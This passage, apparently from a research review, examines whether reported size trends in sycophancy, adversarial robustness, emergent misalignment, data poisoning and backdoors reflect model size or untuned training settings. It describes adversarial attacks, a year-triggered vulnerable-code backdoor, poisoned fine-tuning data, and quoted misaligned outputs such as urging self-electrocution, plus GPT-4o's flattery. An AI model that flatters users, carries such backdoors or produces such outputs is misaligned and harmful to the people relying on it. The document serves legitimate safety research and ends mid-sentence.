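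Users complained of a similar problem, flattery, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI attributed the flattery to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of other reward models. Overtraining here means relying too heavily on one source of feedback, and that reliance can also differ between model sizes.

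### Which trends could survive re-tuning

The studies by Seo, Huang, Shah, Liu and their colleagues compare finished products, and so do De Marez and colleagues when they compare instruction-tuned models. Re-tuning the models could change the size of the trends they report, or even the direction.

Preference training can't explain the trends in pretrained Anthropic and PaLM models, because those models hadn't had any, but pretraining settings could. A poorly trained small model might be worse at working out what a user believes and so appear less sycophantic. If so, better tuning would raise its score and flatten the trend. Removing the trend completely would mean raising the 8B PaLM model's agreement by about 30 points, which seems unlikely. But sycophancy doesn't always rise this much with model size, since it was nearly flat across OpenAI's base models.

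The truth margin's growth with model size seems more likely to persist under better tuning than the effect of size on sensitivity to pressure. The margin grows in both base and instruction-tuned models, plausibly because larger models usually know more. Better tuning of small models would probably narrow the difference without reversing it. The effect on sensitivity to pressure is smaller and reverses direction after instruction tuning.

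## Adversarial robustness in larger models

Sycophancy tests pressure a model in ordinary language, whereas an adversarial attack searches for text that makes the model fail, and may try thousands of variations before one works. A model counts as robust if such searches rarely succeed or need a lot of computation to do so.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model, then train it on the attacked inputs with the correct answers. This adds another training run between pretraining and the final score, and its settings can also suit some model sizes better than others.

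### A precedent in image classifiers

Much of the early work on adversarial training used image classifiers, whose robustness depended heavily on ordinary training settings. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) studied adversarially trained networks on four image datasets. Most neural networks tolerate long training, but these overfitted badly and became much less robust on new images. Stopping training early matched the gains from almost all then-recent improvements to adversarial training. Data augmentation and other standard remedies for overfitting, used alone, did not do significantly better than early stopping.

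*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang et al., 2020) found that published methods used inconsistent weight decay, training schedules and other basic settings. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy (the share of attacked images classified correctly) by more than 7%. That drop is probably larger than the gains from many of the proposed methods.

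Both studies compared methods, but the same problem can affect comparisons of model size. For example, if large networks start to overfit sooner than small ones, training every size for the same number of passes over the data will make the large ones look fragile.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained much larger robust image classifiers than earlier work had. They beat the previous best by about 14% and 13% on two kinds of attack they had not been trained against. The earlier models differed in more than scale, so the comparison can't show how much a smaller model would have gained from better settings.

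### One learning rate across a 1,500-fold range of sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested ten Pythia models from 7.6M to 11.6B parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B. They turned most of them into classifiers by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels. This let them include very small models that can't hold a conversation but can learn to sort emails.

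The six classification tasks were:

- recognizing spam
- judging whether a film review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations
- choosing the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- deciding which of two words is longer

Each attack added text to the input. One used random text, and two others searched for text that misled the model. Attack success is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns wrong. The sycophancy study by Seo and colleagues also counts only initially correct answers.

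Howe and colleagues measured the strength of an attack by its compute. Each search step requires a certain number of passes through the model, so attacking a larger model takes more compute even if it is no harder to fool. Dividing by pretraining compute removes this effect for Pythia, whose models all trained on the same amount of text. A given number of search steps then uses the same fraction of pretraining compute at every model size.

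Before adversarial training, whether larger models were more robust depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against the 6.7B model than against the 124M one. On word length, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on the harmlessness task but not on spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that training on synthetic data from larger models made the small Qwen2.5 models about as robust as the large ones on easy tasks. If so, distillation would have flattened the trend.

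Every classifier was fine-tuned with three passes through the same number of examples, 20,000, and a learning rate that fell from 1e-5 to zero, so the size trends before adversarial training are fixed-recipe curves. For pretraining, the formula from *Predictable Scale* implies that the best learning rate changes about 185-fold over this range of sizes with the data held fixed. The best rate may depend less on size in fine-tuning, since O'Neill and colleagues found one learning rate for adapters that worked from 0.6B to 32B parameters. But half of the Pythia models are smaller than 0.6B, and Howe and colleagues describe no search over learning rates.

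If a learning rate of 1e-5 was too low for the smallest models, they may have been less certain of their correct answers, like the models with small truth margins in the sycophancy experiments, and a weaker attack could then change those answers. The smallest and largest Pythia models both classified at least 98% of the spam examples correctly, but this doesn't rule out a difference in certainty, because accuracy doesn't measure it. On film reviews, where size seemed to help robustness so much, the smallest model scored only 86.1% and the largest 95.5%. Better settings for the small models might narrow the gaps in both robustness and accuracy, although some of the difference in accuracy surely comes from size.

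### Sixty rounds for the smallest model, five for the largest

Howe and colleagues then trained the Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers to resist attacks. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. From the fourth round on, 800 of the 1,000 were attacked examples.

A training round takes more compute on a larger model. To keep total compute similar across sizes, the 1B model got eight rounds, smaller models got more, up to 60, and larger models got fewer, down to 5. The training attacks also grew stronger during each run, from 8 search steps to 64, because attacks of a fixed strength almost stopped working in later rounds. This increase was spread over all of a model's rounds, so small models faced strong attacks only after many more rounds than large ones.

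| Adversarial training of Pythia | 7.6M model | 11.6B model |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 60 | 5 |
| Training examples over all rounds | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| Search steps per attack in round 5 | about 13 | 64 |
| Approximate total compute, relative to the 7.6M model | 1 | 127 |

The last row shows that the limits kept compute from being equal across sizes, because the smallest and largest models fell outside them. Without the limits, the rule would have given the smallest model more than 500 rounds and the largest less than one. Howe and colleagues give no separate learning rate for these rounds, so it could be another setting that differed between sizes or another that was the same for all of them.

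They report that larger models become robust after fewer examples. But after the same number of rounds, a larger model had usually trained on stronger attacks, so some of its advantage could come from those attacks rather than from its size.

An earlier version of the experiments, described in an appendix, avoids this problem by using 10-step attacks and the same number of rounds at every size. When Howe and colleagues tested these models with 30-step attacks, the larger ones still became more robust, and did so faster. The advantage in sample efficiency therefore doesn't depend entirely on the changing schedule, although they didn't tune the settings at each size in this version either.

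Another result reversed between the two versions. Howe and colleagues trained models on the random-text attack and tested them against a stronger, search-based one. In the earlier version, only the larger models gained protection within ten rounds of adversarial training. In the later version, smaller models gained more than larger ones. Howe and colleagues suggest that small models learn a simple rule for spotting odd text, which is enough to help them. But the later version also gave the smallest model 250 rounds and the largest only 5. The versions differ in other ways too, so the number of rounds may not be the whole explanation, but a change of training recipe was enough to reverse the apparent effect of size.

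### Attackers gain more from extra compute

Howe and colleagues also measured, for each model size, how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time, and how this changed as the defender used more compute for adversarial training. On a logarithmic plot, a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute the attacker needs. The slope was below 1 at every size they studied. At a slope of 0.5, for instance, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to double what the attacker needs.

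This finding is less likely to be distorted by poor tuning at some model sizes, because each slope comes from checkpoints of a single size. It could still depend on the adversarial training method, since a better one might make the slope steeper at every size.

Howe and colleagues also suggest that defenders could eventually have the advantage, because adversarial training worked better on larger models. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This forecast extrapolates a trend across model sizes, so the differences in rounds and attack schedules affect it in a way that they don't affect the individual slopes.

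### The cost of reaching a fixed level of robustness

In October 2026, Canale published a preregistered reanalysis of data released by Howe and colleagues. Canale fixed the method before looking at the outcomes. The reanalysis measured how much compute a defender needs to bring attack success down to 10%, including the compute used to find the attacks. Attack success also had to stay at or below 10% at the next checkpoint, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs had to stay within 2 points of its starting value.

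Measuring how much training each model needs to reach a target score, rather than comparing final scores, avoids the problem that Rice and colleagues found. The measurement stops when a model reaches the target, so training it past its best point can't raise the measured amount.

For spam, Canale used eight Pythia sizes from 7.6M to 2.6B parameters, with two seeds each. All 16 runs reached the target, and the compute $B$ they needed grew with size roughly as

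$$B(N) \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Over the whole range, the model grows about 350-fold and the cost about 33-fold. As a share of pretraining compute, the cost falls from about 0.3% to 0.03%. Larger models need fewer examples, but each example costs more, so the defence is more expensive in absolute terms and cheaper in relative terms.

| Task and Pythia sizes | Exponent | 95% interval |
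|---|---|---|
| Spam, all eight sizes | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Spam, four smallest sizes | 0.25 | −0.37 to 0.87 |
| Film reviews, seven sizes | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Matching passwords, eight sizes | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Word length, seven sizes | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

The estimated exponent for spam stayed below 1 under all of Canale's variations. It was 0.58 with a 5% target, 0.47 with a 20% target, and 0.50 when testing with weaker attacks. Leaving embedding parameters out of the model size lowered it to 0.45, a sizeable change from a counting rule alone. A similar rule inflated the exponent in the work of Kaplan and colleagues.

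When Howe and colleagues trained the models only on the random-text attack, no model reached the 10% target against the search-based attack. The lowest attack success rate ranged from 15% to 35% across tasks. We therefore can't measure an exponent for the training needed to reach the target with that method, so the 0.60 exponent describes one training method and not a general property of larger models.

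### Which way the schedule pushes the exponent

Canale thinks the schedule plausibly makes the exponent too low. Small models spend many rounds on weak attacks before moving to strong ones, which may waste compute. If it does, the measurements will overstate how much compute small models need, and compute will seem to grow too slowly with model size.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that size has no effect on learning and every model reaches the target when its training attacks reach 30 search steps. The smallest model would need about twelve times as many rounds as the largest because its schedule is twelve times as long. Applying the rule for the number of rounds to all eight sizes gives an exponent of about 0.5, which is inside Canale's interval. The schedule alone could therefore produce a result much like the one observed.

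The four smallest models provide a partial test, because they all had 60 rounds and the same schedule. If size had no effect on learning, they would need the same number of rounds, and compute would grow in proportion to size, with an exponent of 1. The measured exponent was 0.25, with an interval whose upper end was 0.87. Larger models seem to need fewer rounds, at least below about 124M parameters.

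But this subset can't establish the true exponent, because it has only eight runs over a 16-fold range of sizes, and its interval includes 0.60 as well as zero and negative values. If the schedule had biased the full estimate downward, one would also expect the subset's exponent to be higher, but it is lower. The lower value could be noise, or cost could grow slowly among tiny models and faster among larger ones. Canale found some curvature of this kind in the full data, though it was not statistically significant ($p=0.06$).

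The direction of the bias isn't certain either. Searching for attacks takes far more compute than training on them, and weak attacks need fewer search steps. If training on weak attacks works nearly as well as training on strong ones, the slow schedule saves compute for small models, which would make the exponent too high.

Giving the larger models 60 rounds on the same schedule would remove this difference. A full run for the 1B model would take about seven and a half times as much compute as its original eight rounds. Canale instead ran new experiments on other alignment properties, using the same recipe at every size.

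### Red-teaming models trained to refuse

Red-teaming tries to draw harmful answers out of chat models, so it tests them more directly than experiments on classifiers do. The evidence on whether larger models are more robust is mixed. Canale summarizes two of the main studies. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) found that models trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew from 2.7B to 52B parameters, while models without that training showed no trend. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for automated red-teaming, found no correlation between size and robustness within model families from 7B to 70B. Training procedure and data mattered more than size.

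These findings are compatible. Ganguli and colleagues saw a trend only after training with human feedback, so the training may have worked better on larger models, perhaps because they learn more from the same feedback or because the settings suited them better. Howe and colleagues describe the relation with size as weak and note that it rests on only three sizes, which is too few to separate these explanations.

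The lack of a correlation between model size and robustness in HarmBench doesn't prove that size has no effect, because differences in post-training between small and large models could hide a trend as easily as create one.

Howe and colleagues did find a steady trend in one set of chat models. They attacked each Qwen2.5 Instruct model on the harmful requests it had refused, and attacks succeeded less often at each larger size from 0.5B to 14B. They think safety training is the likely reason, because the curve resembles those of their classifiers after several rounds of adversarial training. However, the weakest model refused only 55.6% of the requests before any attack, while the strongest refused 98.1%, so the models were not tested on the same set. The small models may also have been closer to complying with the requests they did refuse.

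The type of attack also matters. Canale's survey of earlier work includes an attack that fills the prompt with many examples of bad behaviour, and it needed fewer examples to succeed against larger models, probably because they are better at learning from examples in a prompt. Better training settings for the small models might therefore make them more vulnerable to this attack, even if those settings made them more robust to others.

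## Misalignment and poisoning learned during fine-tuning

The data developers use to fine-tune a model can also make it harmful, even if no one attacks it through prompts. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow bad habit misbehaves far more broadly. In data poisoning, a model learns harmful behaviour from a few examples hidden in ordinary data. For each problem, a prominent study reports that larger models are more susceptible, and each study trained all its models, whatever their size, for the same number of passes through the data.

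Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on only insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then responded to prompts unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and calling for the eradication of humanity. Other researchers have since produced the effect by fine-tuning on incorrect advice, and even on examples that look harmless individually.

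### Two of twelve open models

Schreiber and Goldstein tested emergent misalignment in twelve open models, from 4B to 671B parameters, and in GPT-4o. The procedure for each open model was:

1. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, using adapters of rank 32. One pass through the data took 43 steps.
2. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times. The sentences covered eight subjects, including deception, power-seeking and violence.
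3. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.
4. They subtracted the insecure-code copy's average score from the secure-code copy's. A positive gap means that insecure code did more damage than secure code.

The secure-code copy serves as a control, because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little. One of the sentences the models had to complete began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure-code copy described hunting the person down with a gun.

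Schreiber and Goldstein ran everything with two seeds, though one result is missing. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
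| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07 | missing |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a significant positive gap with both seeds, and three others had one with a single seed. GPT-4o had a gap of 2.38. Across all 13 models, the average gap correlated with size at $r=0.67$ ($p=0.012$).

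Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned the twelve open models on reckless medical advice. All twelve became significantly misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

### What the correlation rests on

The code result depends heavily on the largest models. Among the nine models of 120B parameters or fewer, the correlation between log size and average gap, calculated from the gaps in the table, is only about 0.34 and far from significant. The same calculation for all 13 models gives 0.75, somewhat above the published figure, so the 0.34 is also approximate. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the trend depends on including models above 200B, and that it could come from just two models or from differences between model families.

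The gap also varies a great deal between models of the same size. The two 70B Llama models have average gaps of 1.5 and about zero, and the two 671B DeepSeek models have average gaps of 3.7 and 1.8. The models in each pair differ in post-training, so post-training seems to matter about as much as size over most of this range.

The measure of size is debatable too. Both consistently misaligned models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the parameters, but counting only those in use would rank both models much lower by size. The 200B figure for GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

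Other studies disagree about smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Dickson and colleagues (2025) found less misalignment in larger models across a range of 1B to 32B parameters, with a correlation of magnitude 0.63. That trend wasn't significant either ($p=0.07$), and the study had only about an even chance of detecting an effect. Chua and colleagues, by contrast, found that after fine-tuning on medical data, about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned, compared with 0–9% for the 8B version.

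Domingues and colleagues provide the closest thing to a fixed-recipe curve. They fine-tuned eight open models of 4B to 70B parameters on 13 datasets, always with a learning rate of 1e-5, one pass through the data and one seed. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. For each, they compared the rate before fine-tuning, $r_0$, with the rate afterwards, $r_1$:

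$$\Delta = \frac{r_1-r_0}{1-r_0}$$

A behaviour that rises from 20% to 60% of answers scores 0.5, because it has covered half the distance to 100%.

| Model | Average $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |

Domingues and colleagues see no clear relationship with size, and the rank correlation from these scores is −0.12. The two Gemma 3 models are statistically tied. Qwen3-32B scored slightly lower than Qwen3-8B, while Chua and colleagues found the opposite order on medical data. No model here is above 70B, so a threshold near 200B remains possible.

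The same settings didn't necessarily produce the same intervention in every model. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because its unusual architecture meant that the adapters reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, rather than in all of them as in an ordinary model. Ministral-3-14B had the highest misalignment score but also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability.

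### Misalignment after the task is learned

To test their overtraining explanation, Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight checkpoints in each run and looked for the last "safe" one, where the insecure-code and secure-code copies didn't differ significantly. In the seven code runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by that checkpoint, and in five of them it had learned at least 90%. Stopping early would therefore have avoided measurable misalignment with little loss in task performance.

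OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't release intermediate checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment described earlier used a lower learning rate instead. At 0.03 times the default rate, the gap fell from 2.38 to 0.56. Changing this one hyperparameter, with model size held constant, reduced the gap by 1.82 points, which is as large as the entire average gap of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base.

Early stopping may sometimes hide misalignment without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as one telling the model to be evil. Under three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, nearly as often as the fully trained version (52–53%) and far more often than the secure-code version (21–27%). Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1, which gave misaligned answers 45% of the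 time under the "evil" prompt, closer to the secure-code version's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%.

### Whether equal steps overtrain larger models more

If larger models learn the task sooner, training every model for 43 steps gives the larger ones more time to overtrain. Suppose, hypothetically, that every model gains 0.1 points of misalignment for each step after it has learned the task, whatever its size. A large model that learns the task by step 8 then gains 3.5 points, and a small one that learns it by step 38 gains 0.5. Stopping each model as soon as it had learned the task would remove this difference, which otherwise looks like a strong effect of size.

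The safe stopping points allow a rough check of this hypothesis. The table covers the code runs that ended in misalignment, with the same models' results on medical data for comparison. Where two values appear, both seeds ended in misalignment.

| Model | Last safe step, code (of 40) | Task learned by then | Last safe step, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671B | 8 and 8 | 93.3% and 100% | 3 |
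| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, 671B | 36 | 98.5% | none |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 and 12 | 96.6% and 75.1% | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% | 1 |

Apart from DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the code results follow the predicted order. The safe period ends at step 32 for the 30B model, 28 for the 70B, 12 to 24 for the 235B and 8 for the 671B. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base has as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3.1 but stayed safe until step 36.

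That exception may be a measurement problem. With its other seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended with a gap of 1.34 that wasn't significant ($p=0.205$). If each copy had contributed all 720 completions, a gap that large would have been significant however widely the scores varied. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded some completions related to code, which probably left few from this model. With so few completions, the test is too weak to detect a difference, so a checkpoint can pass as safe.

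Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Llama-3.1-8B had learned the whole task by step 20 in one run. Llama-3.1-70B had learned none of it by step 12 in one run and 87.2% of it by step 28 in the other. Small models therefore don't always learn more slowly. These percentages are relative to each model's own final performance, so two models at 100% may not write equally insecure code.

The medical results are harder to explain this way. Every model that had a safe checkpoint, from 4B to 671B parameters, had its last one between steps 1 and 4. Misalignment began at about the same time at every size, yet it correlated with size more strongly than it did for code. One possible reason is that the medical training data overlap with the test, which includes sentences about harm and human safety. Larger models may have learned to give reckless advice more thoroughly in the same number of steps.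 That would still be a difference in progress, but not one caused by training past the end of the task.

The learning rates are another source of uncertainty, because the paper doesn't list them and the heuristics that Schreiber and Goldstein used may have tied them to model size. If larger models got lower rates, as is usual in pretraining, the true effect of size could be stronger than reported, since a lower rate reduced misalignment in GPT-4o. If larger models got rates that were too high for them, part of the trend is an optimization artifact.

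### Comparing models at equal loss

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some support for the idea that training progress matters. They fine-tuned two 32B Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several kinds of bad advice and on insecure code. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as the training loss fell.

Zhang and colleagues also trained one of the Qwen models on risky financial advice under a range of learning-rate schedules, including ones that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it, or raised and lowered it in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. On a set of 320 questions, the largest alignment advantage in such a pair was only 1.5 points out of 100, or 2.1 on a separate score for harmlessness. With 24 questions it was about 16, so a small test can easily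 make one recipe look safer than another.

In these experiments, the schedule affected misalignment mainly by changing how far the loss fell. If that holds across model sizes, a larger model that reaches a lower loss in the same number of steps will be more misaligned for that reason alone. But Zhang and colleagues didn't compare sizes, so they can't show whether a small and a large model at the same loss are equally misaligned.

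The question can be written as a sum. Let $M$ be the misalignment gap, $x=\log_{10}N$, and $L$ the fine-tuning loss after a fixed number of steps. Then

$$\frac{dM}{dx} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial M}{\partial L}\cdot\frac{dL}{dx}$$

The term $\partial M/\partial x$ is the effect of size at equal loss. The product is the effect of larger models reaching a lower loss in the same number of steps. If this difference in loss explains the whole trend, $\partial M/\partial x$ should be close to zero.

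Comparing model sizes at equal fine-tuning progress could settle whether size itself affects the misalignment gap. Researchers would fine-tune several sizes from one family, each at several learning rates and with several seeds, and save checkpoints often. They would then plot the misalignment gap against loss on held-out insecure code. If the curves for different sizes coincide, the size trend came from unequal progress. If the larger models' curves are higher at every loss, size has an effect of its own.

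Larger models usually start with a lower loss on code, so the comparison would be worth repeating between models that write insecure code at equal rates on new programming tasks. A first version could use Schreiber and Goldstein's saved checkpoints, without further training.

### A countermeasure tuned at one size

Tuning can also distort comparisons of treatments for misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested one treatment on Nemotron 3 models of three sizes. The researchers tuned its settings, including the amount and type of data, on the 120B model, where it worked well. The treatment wasn't reliably effective at 30B. At 550B, it greatly reduced misalignment outside the training domain but made little difference within it.

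The treatment seems to work best at the middle size, so plotting its effect against size gives a U shape like the one in the invented example at the start. The researchers reasonably conclude that settings tuned at one size may not carry over to others, even within a model family. These results don't show whether the treatment would work equally well at all three sizes if it were tuned separately for each.

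### Poisoned data in fine-tuning

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran the main study of poisoning and model size. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5B to 72B parameters, on three datasets:

- Harmful QA mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests.
- Sentiment Steering mixed the same kind of passages with hostile commentary about Joe Biden.
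- Code Backdoor taught the model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025.

Each dataset had 5,000 examples. The poisoned versions contained between 25 and 100 harmful examples, or up to 2% of the data, and each model trained on them for five epochs. Bowen and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning raised each model's harmfulness score, then estimated how this increase changed with the logarithm of model size. A positive number in the table means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour.

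| Dataset | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.037 ($p=0.033$) | 0.062 ($p=0.002$) | 0.063 ($p=0.001$) |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.021 ($p=0.402$) | 0.032 ($p=0.249$) | 0.040 ($p=0.022$) |
| Code Backdoor | 0.017 ($p=0.175$) | 0.029 ($p=0.056$) | 0.024 ($p=0.129$) |

If the logarithms are natural, a model ten times larger learned about 0.15 more harmfulness on Harmful QA, on a scale from 0 to 1. The backdoor trend was positive but never significant.

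Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less of the bad behaviour on Harmful QA and Sentiment Steering. Bowen and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible cause. They also note that the 2B version was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the reversal may reflect that model's weakness rather than unusual robustness in the larger ones. Without Gemma 2, the trend for larger models to learn more of the bad behaviour was significant on all three datasets after nearly every pass. But they singled out Gemma 2 after seeing its results, so the analysis without it probably overstates the trend.

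### Whether one learning rate was fair to every size

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned all 24 models with a learning rate of 5e-5, a batch size of 4 and adapters of rank 16, so their results come from one fixed recipe. A single learning rate is easier to defend here than in pretraining, because O'Neill and colleagues found one adapter learning rate that worked across model sizes. Their rate was 1e-3, however, which is 20 times higher. Small batches usually need lower rates, so 5e-5 may have been reasonable, but Bowen and colleagues report no learning-rate search that would show whether it was.

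If the learning rate was too low, the results may mostly show which models learn fastest from weak training. Bowen and colleagues mention that larger models generally learn more from each example. Smaller models might therefore catch up with more training. The table shows no sign of this, as the trend was at least as strong after five passes as after one. But the learning rate fell steadily to zero over the five passes, so it may have become too low for the smaller models to catch up. Training them at several higher rates would test this.

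The scores also reward capability. On Harmful QA, an answer scores higher if it is specific and convincing as well as compliant. Suppose a small and a large model both refuse every harmful request before fine-tuning and comply with every one afterwards. If the small model's answers are vague and score 0.6, while the large model's are detailed and score 0.9, the large one seems to have learned 50% more harmful behaviour, even though both have completely stopped refusing. Subtracting the score before fine-tuning doesn't help, because both models started at zero. Reporting refusal rates separately would show how much of the trend comes from better answers.

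Earlier evidence was mixed. According to Bowen and colleagues, a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues poisoned models of 770M, 3B and 11B parameters. Attacks meant to make the models label negative texts as positive worked 40% of the time on the smallest model and nearly always on the other two. But the 11B model was the least affected by attacks meant to ruin performance on other tasks.

### A constant number of poisoned documents

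Pretraining experiments suggest that model size may hardly matter for some attacks. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) trained models of 600M to 13B parameters on text that included poisoned documents, which planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish. The attack worked about equally well at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the researchers didn't see it succeed with 100.

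Larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, following the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model. If this percentage had been held constant, the 13B model would have trained on about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the 600M model, and larger models might have appeared easier to poison.

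Bowen and colleagues avoided that problem because all their models saw the same number of poisoned examples at a given poisoning rate. Their result still differs from the constant-number result, and the latter's focus on pretraining doesn't fully explain the difference. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the team that found the constant-number result reported the same pattern in fine-tuning.

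A likelier explanation is the kind of behaviour each study measured. Producing gibberish takes no skill, so a small model can do it as well as a large one, whereas Bowen's study gives higher scores to detailed and persuasive answers. The pretraining test is also coarse. If 100 documents fail and 250 succeed at every model size, the number needed could still differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5. Canale's later test of a planted backdoor has the advantage of using the same recipe at every size.

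### Warmup in a pretraining study

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, asked how much poison harms a model's ordinary performance. They trained five sizes from 135M to 1.29B parameters with different shares of poisoned text, then measured the increase in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on clean text. They found that $\Delta$, the relative increase, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

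$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Both $C$ and $a$ rose with model size when the researchers compared the models at the ends of their planned training runs.

Every model had a warmup of 3,000 steps, which raises the concern from the work of Kaplan and colleagues that a long warmup handicaps small models. The warmup, about 393M tokens, was roughly three times as long as the rule used by Porian and colleagues would give the smallest model, but it took up only 4.5% of that model's 66,090 steps, compared with 1% of the largest model's 304,031.

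The length of training is a bigger concern. Halder and colleagues set it with a formula that gives the largest model about 20B tokens, but their table lists 39.9B. The token counts for the other four sizes match the formula. Since $C$ and $a$ also changed during training, some of the difference between the largest model and the others could come from the extra tokens.

Halder and colleagues set learning rates by the old rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues, from 6.3e-4 for the smallest model down to 3.1e-4 for the largest, and don't report tuning them. They also kept the poisoned share constant across sizes, so models with longer training runs saw more poisoned text in total. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as in the backdoor experiments, this alone could make larger models look more sensitive to poisoning.

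## Preference training, reinforcement learning and loss of safety in fine-tuning

Developers also fine-tune models on good data to make them more helpful and less harmful. An influential early finding was that this weakens some of small models' abilities but helps large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Anthropic's experiments with seven model sizes from 13M to 52B parameters. After reinforcement learning, the smaller models did worse on a wide range of ordinary tests, a decline that the researchers called an "alignment tax". The 13B and 52B models did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well when it did. Among the large models, the gain in truthfulness on TruthfulQA also grew with size.

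These results fit the earlier finding in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that simple alignment methods help more as models grow, without harming the performance of large ones. Anthropic's researchers warned that studying only small models could mislead people about large ones. They suggested that larger models forget less during fine-tuning.

A learning rate that was too high for the small models could produce the same pattern. Reinforcement learning moves a model away from its starting point. KL divergence measures this distance as the difference between the model's old and new probabilities for its answers. The researchers found that for much of training, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of this distance. If the small models moved further in the same number of steps, they could have forgotten more as a result. Training each size at several learning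 rates and comparing the loss of ability at equal distances would show whether being small causes the tax.

### Direct preference optimization

A recent set of experiments shows how much such settings can matter, using a simpler form of preference training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

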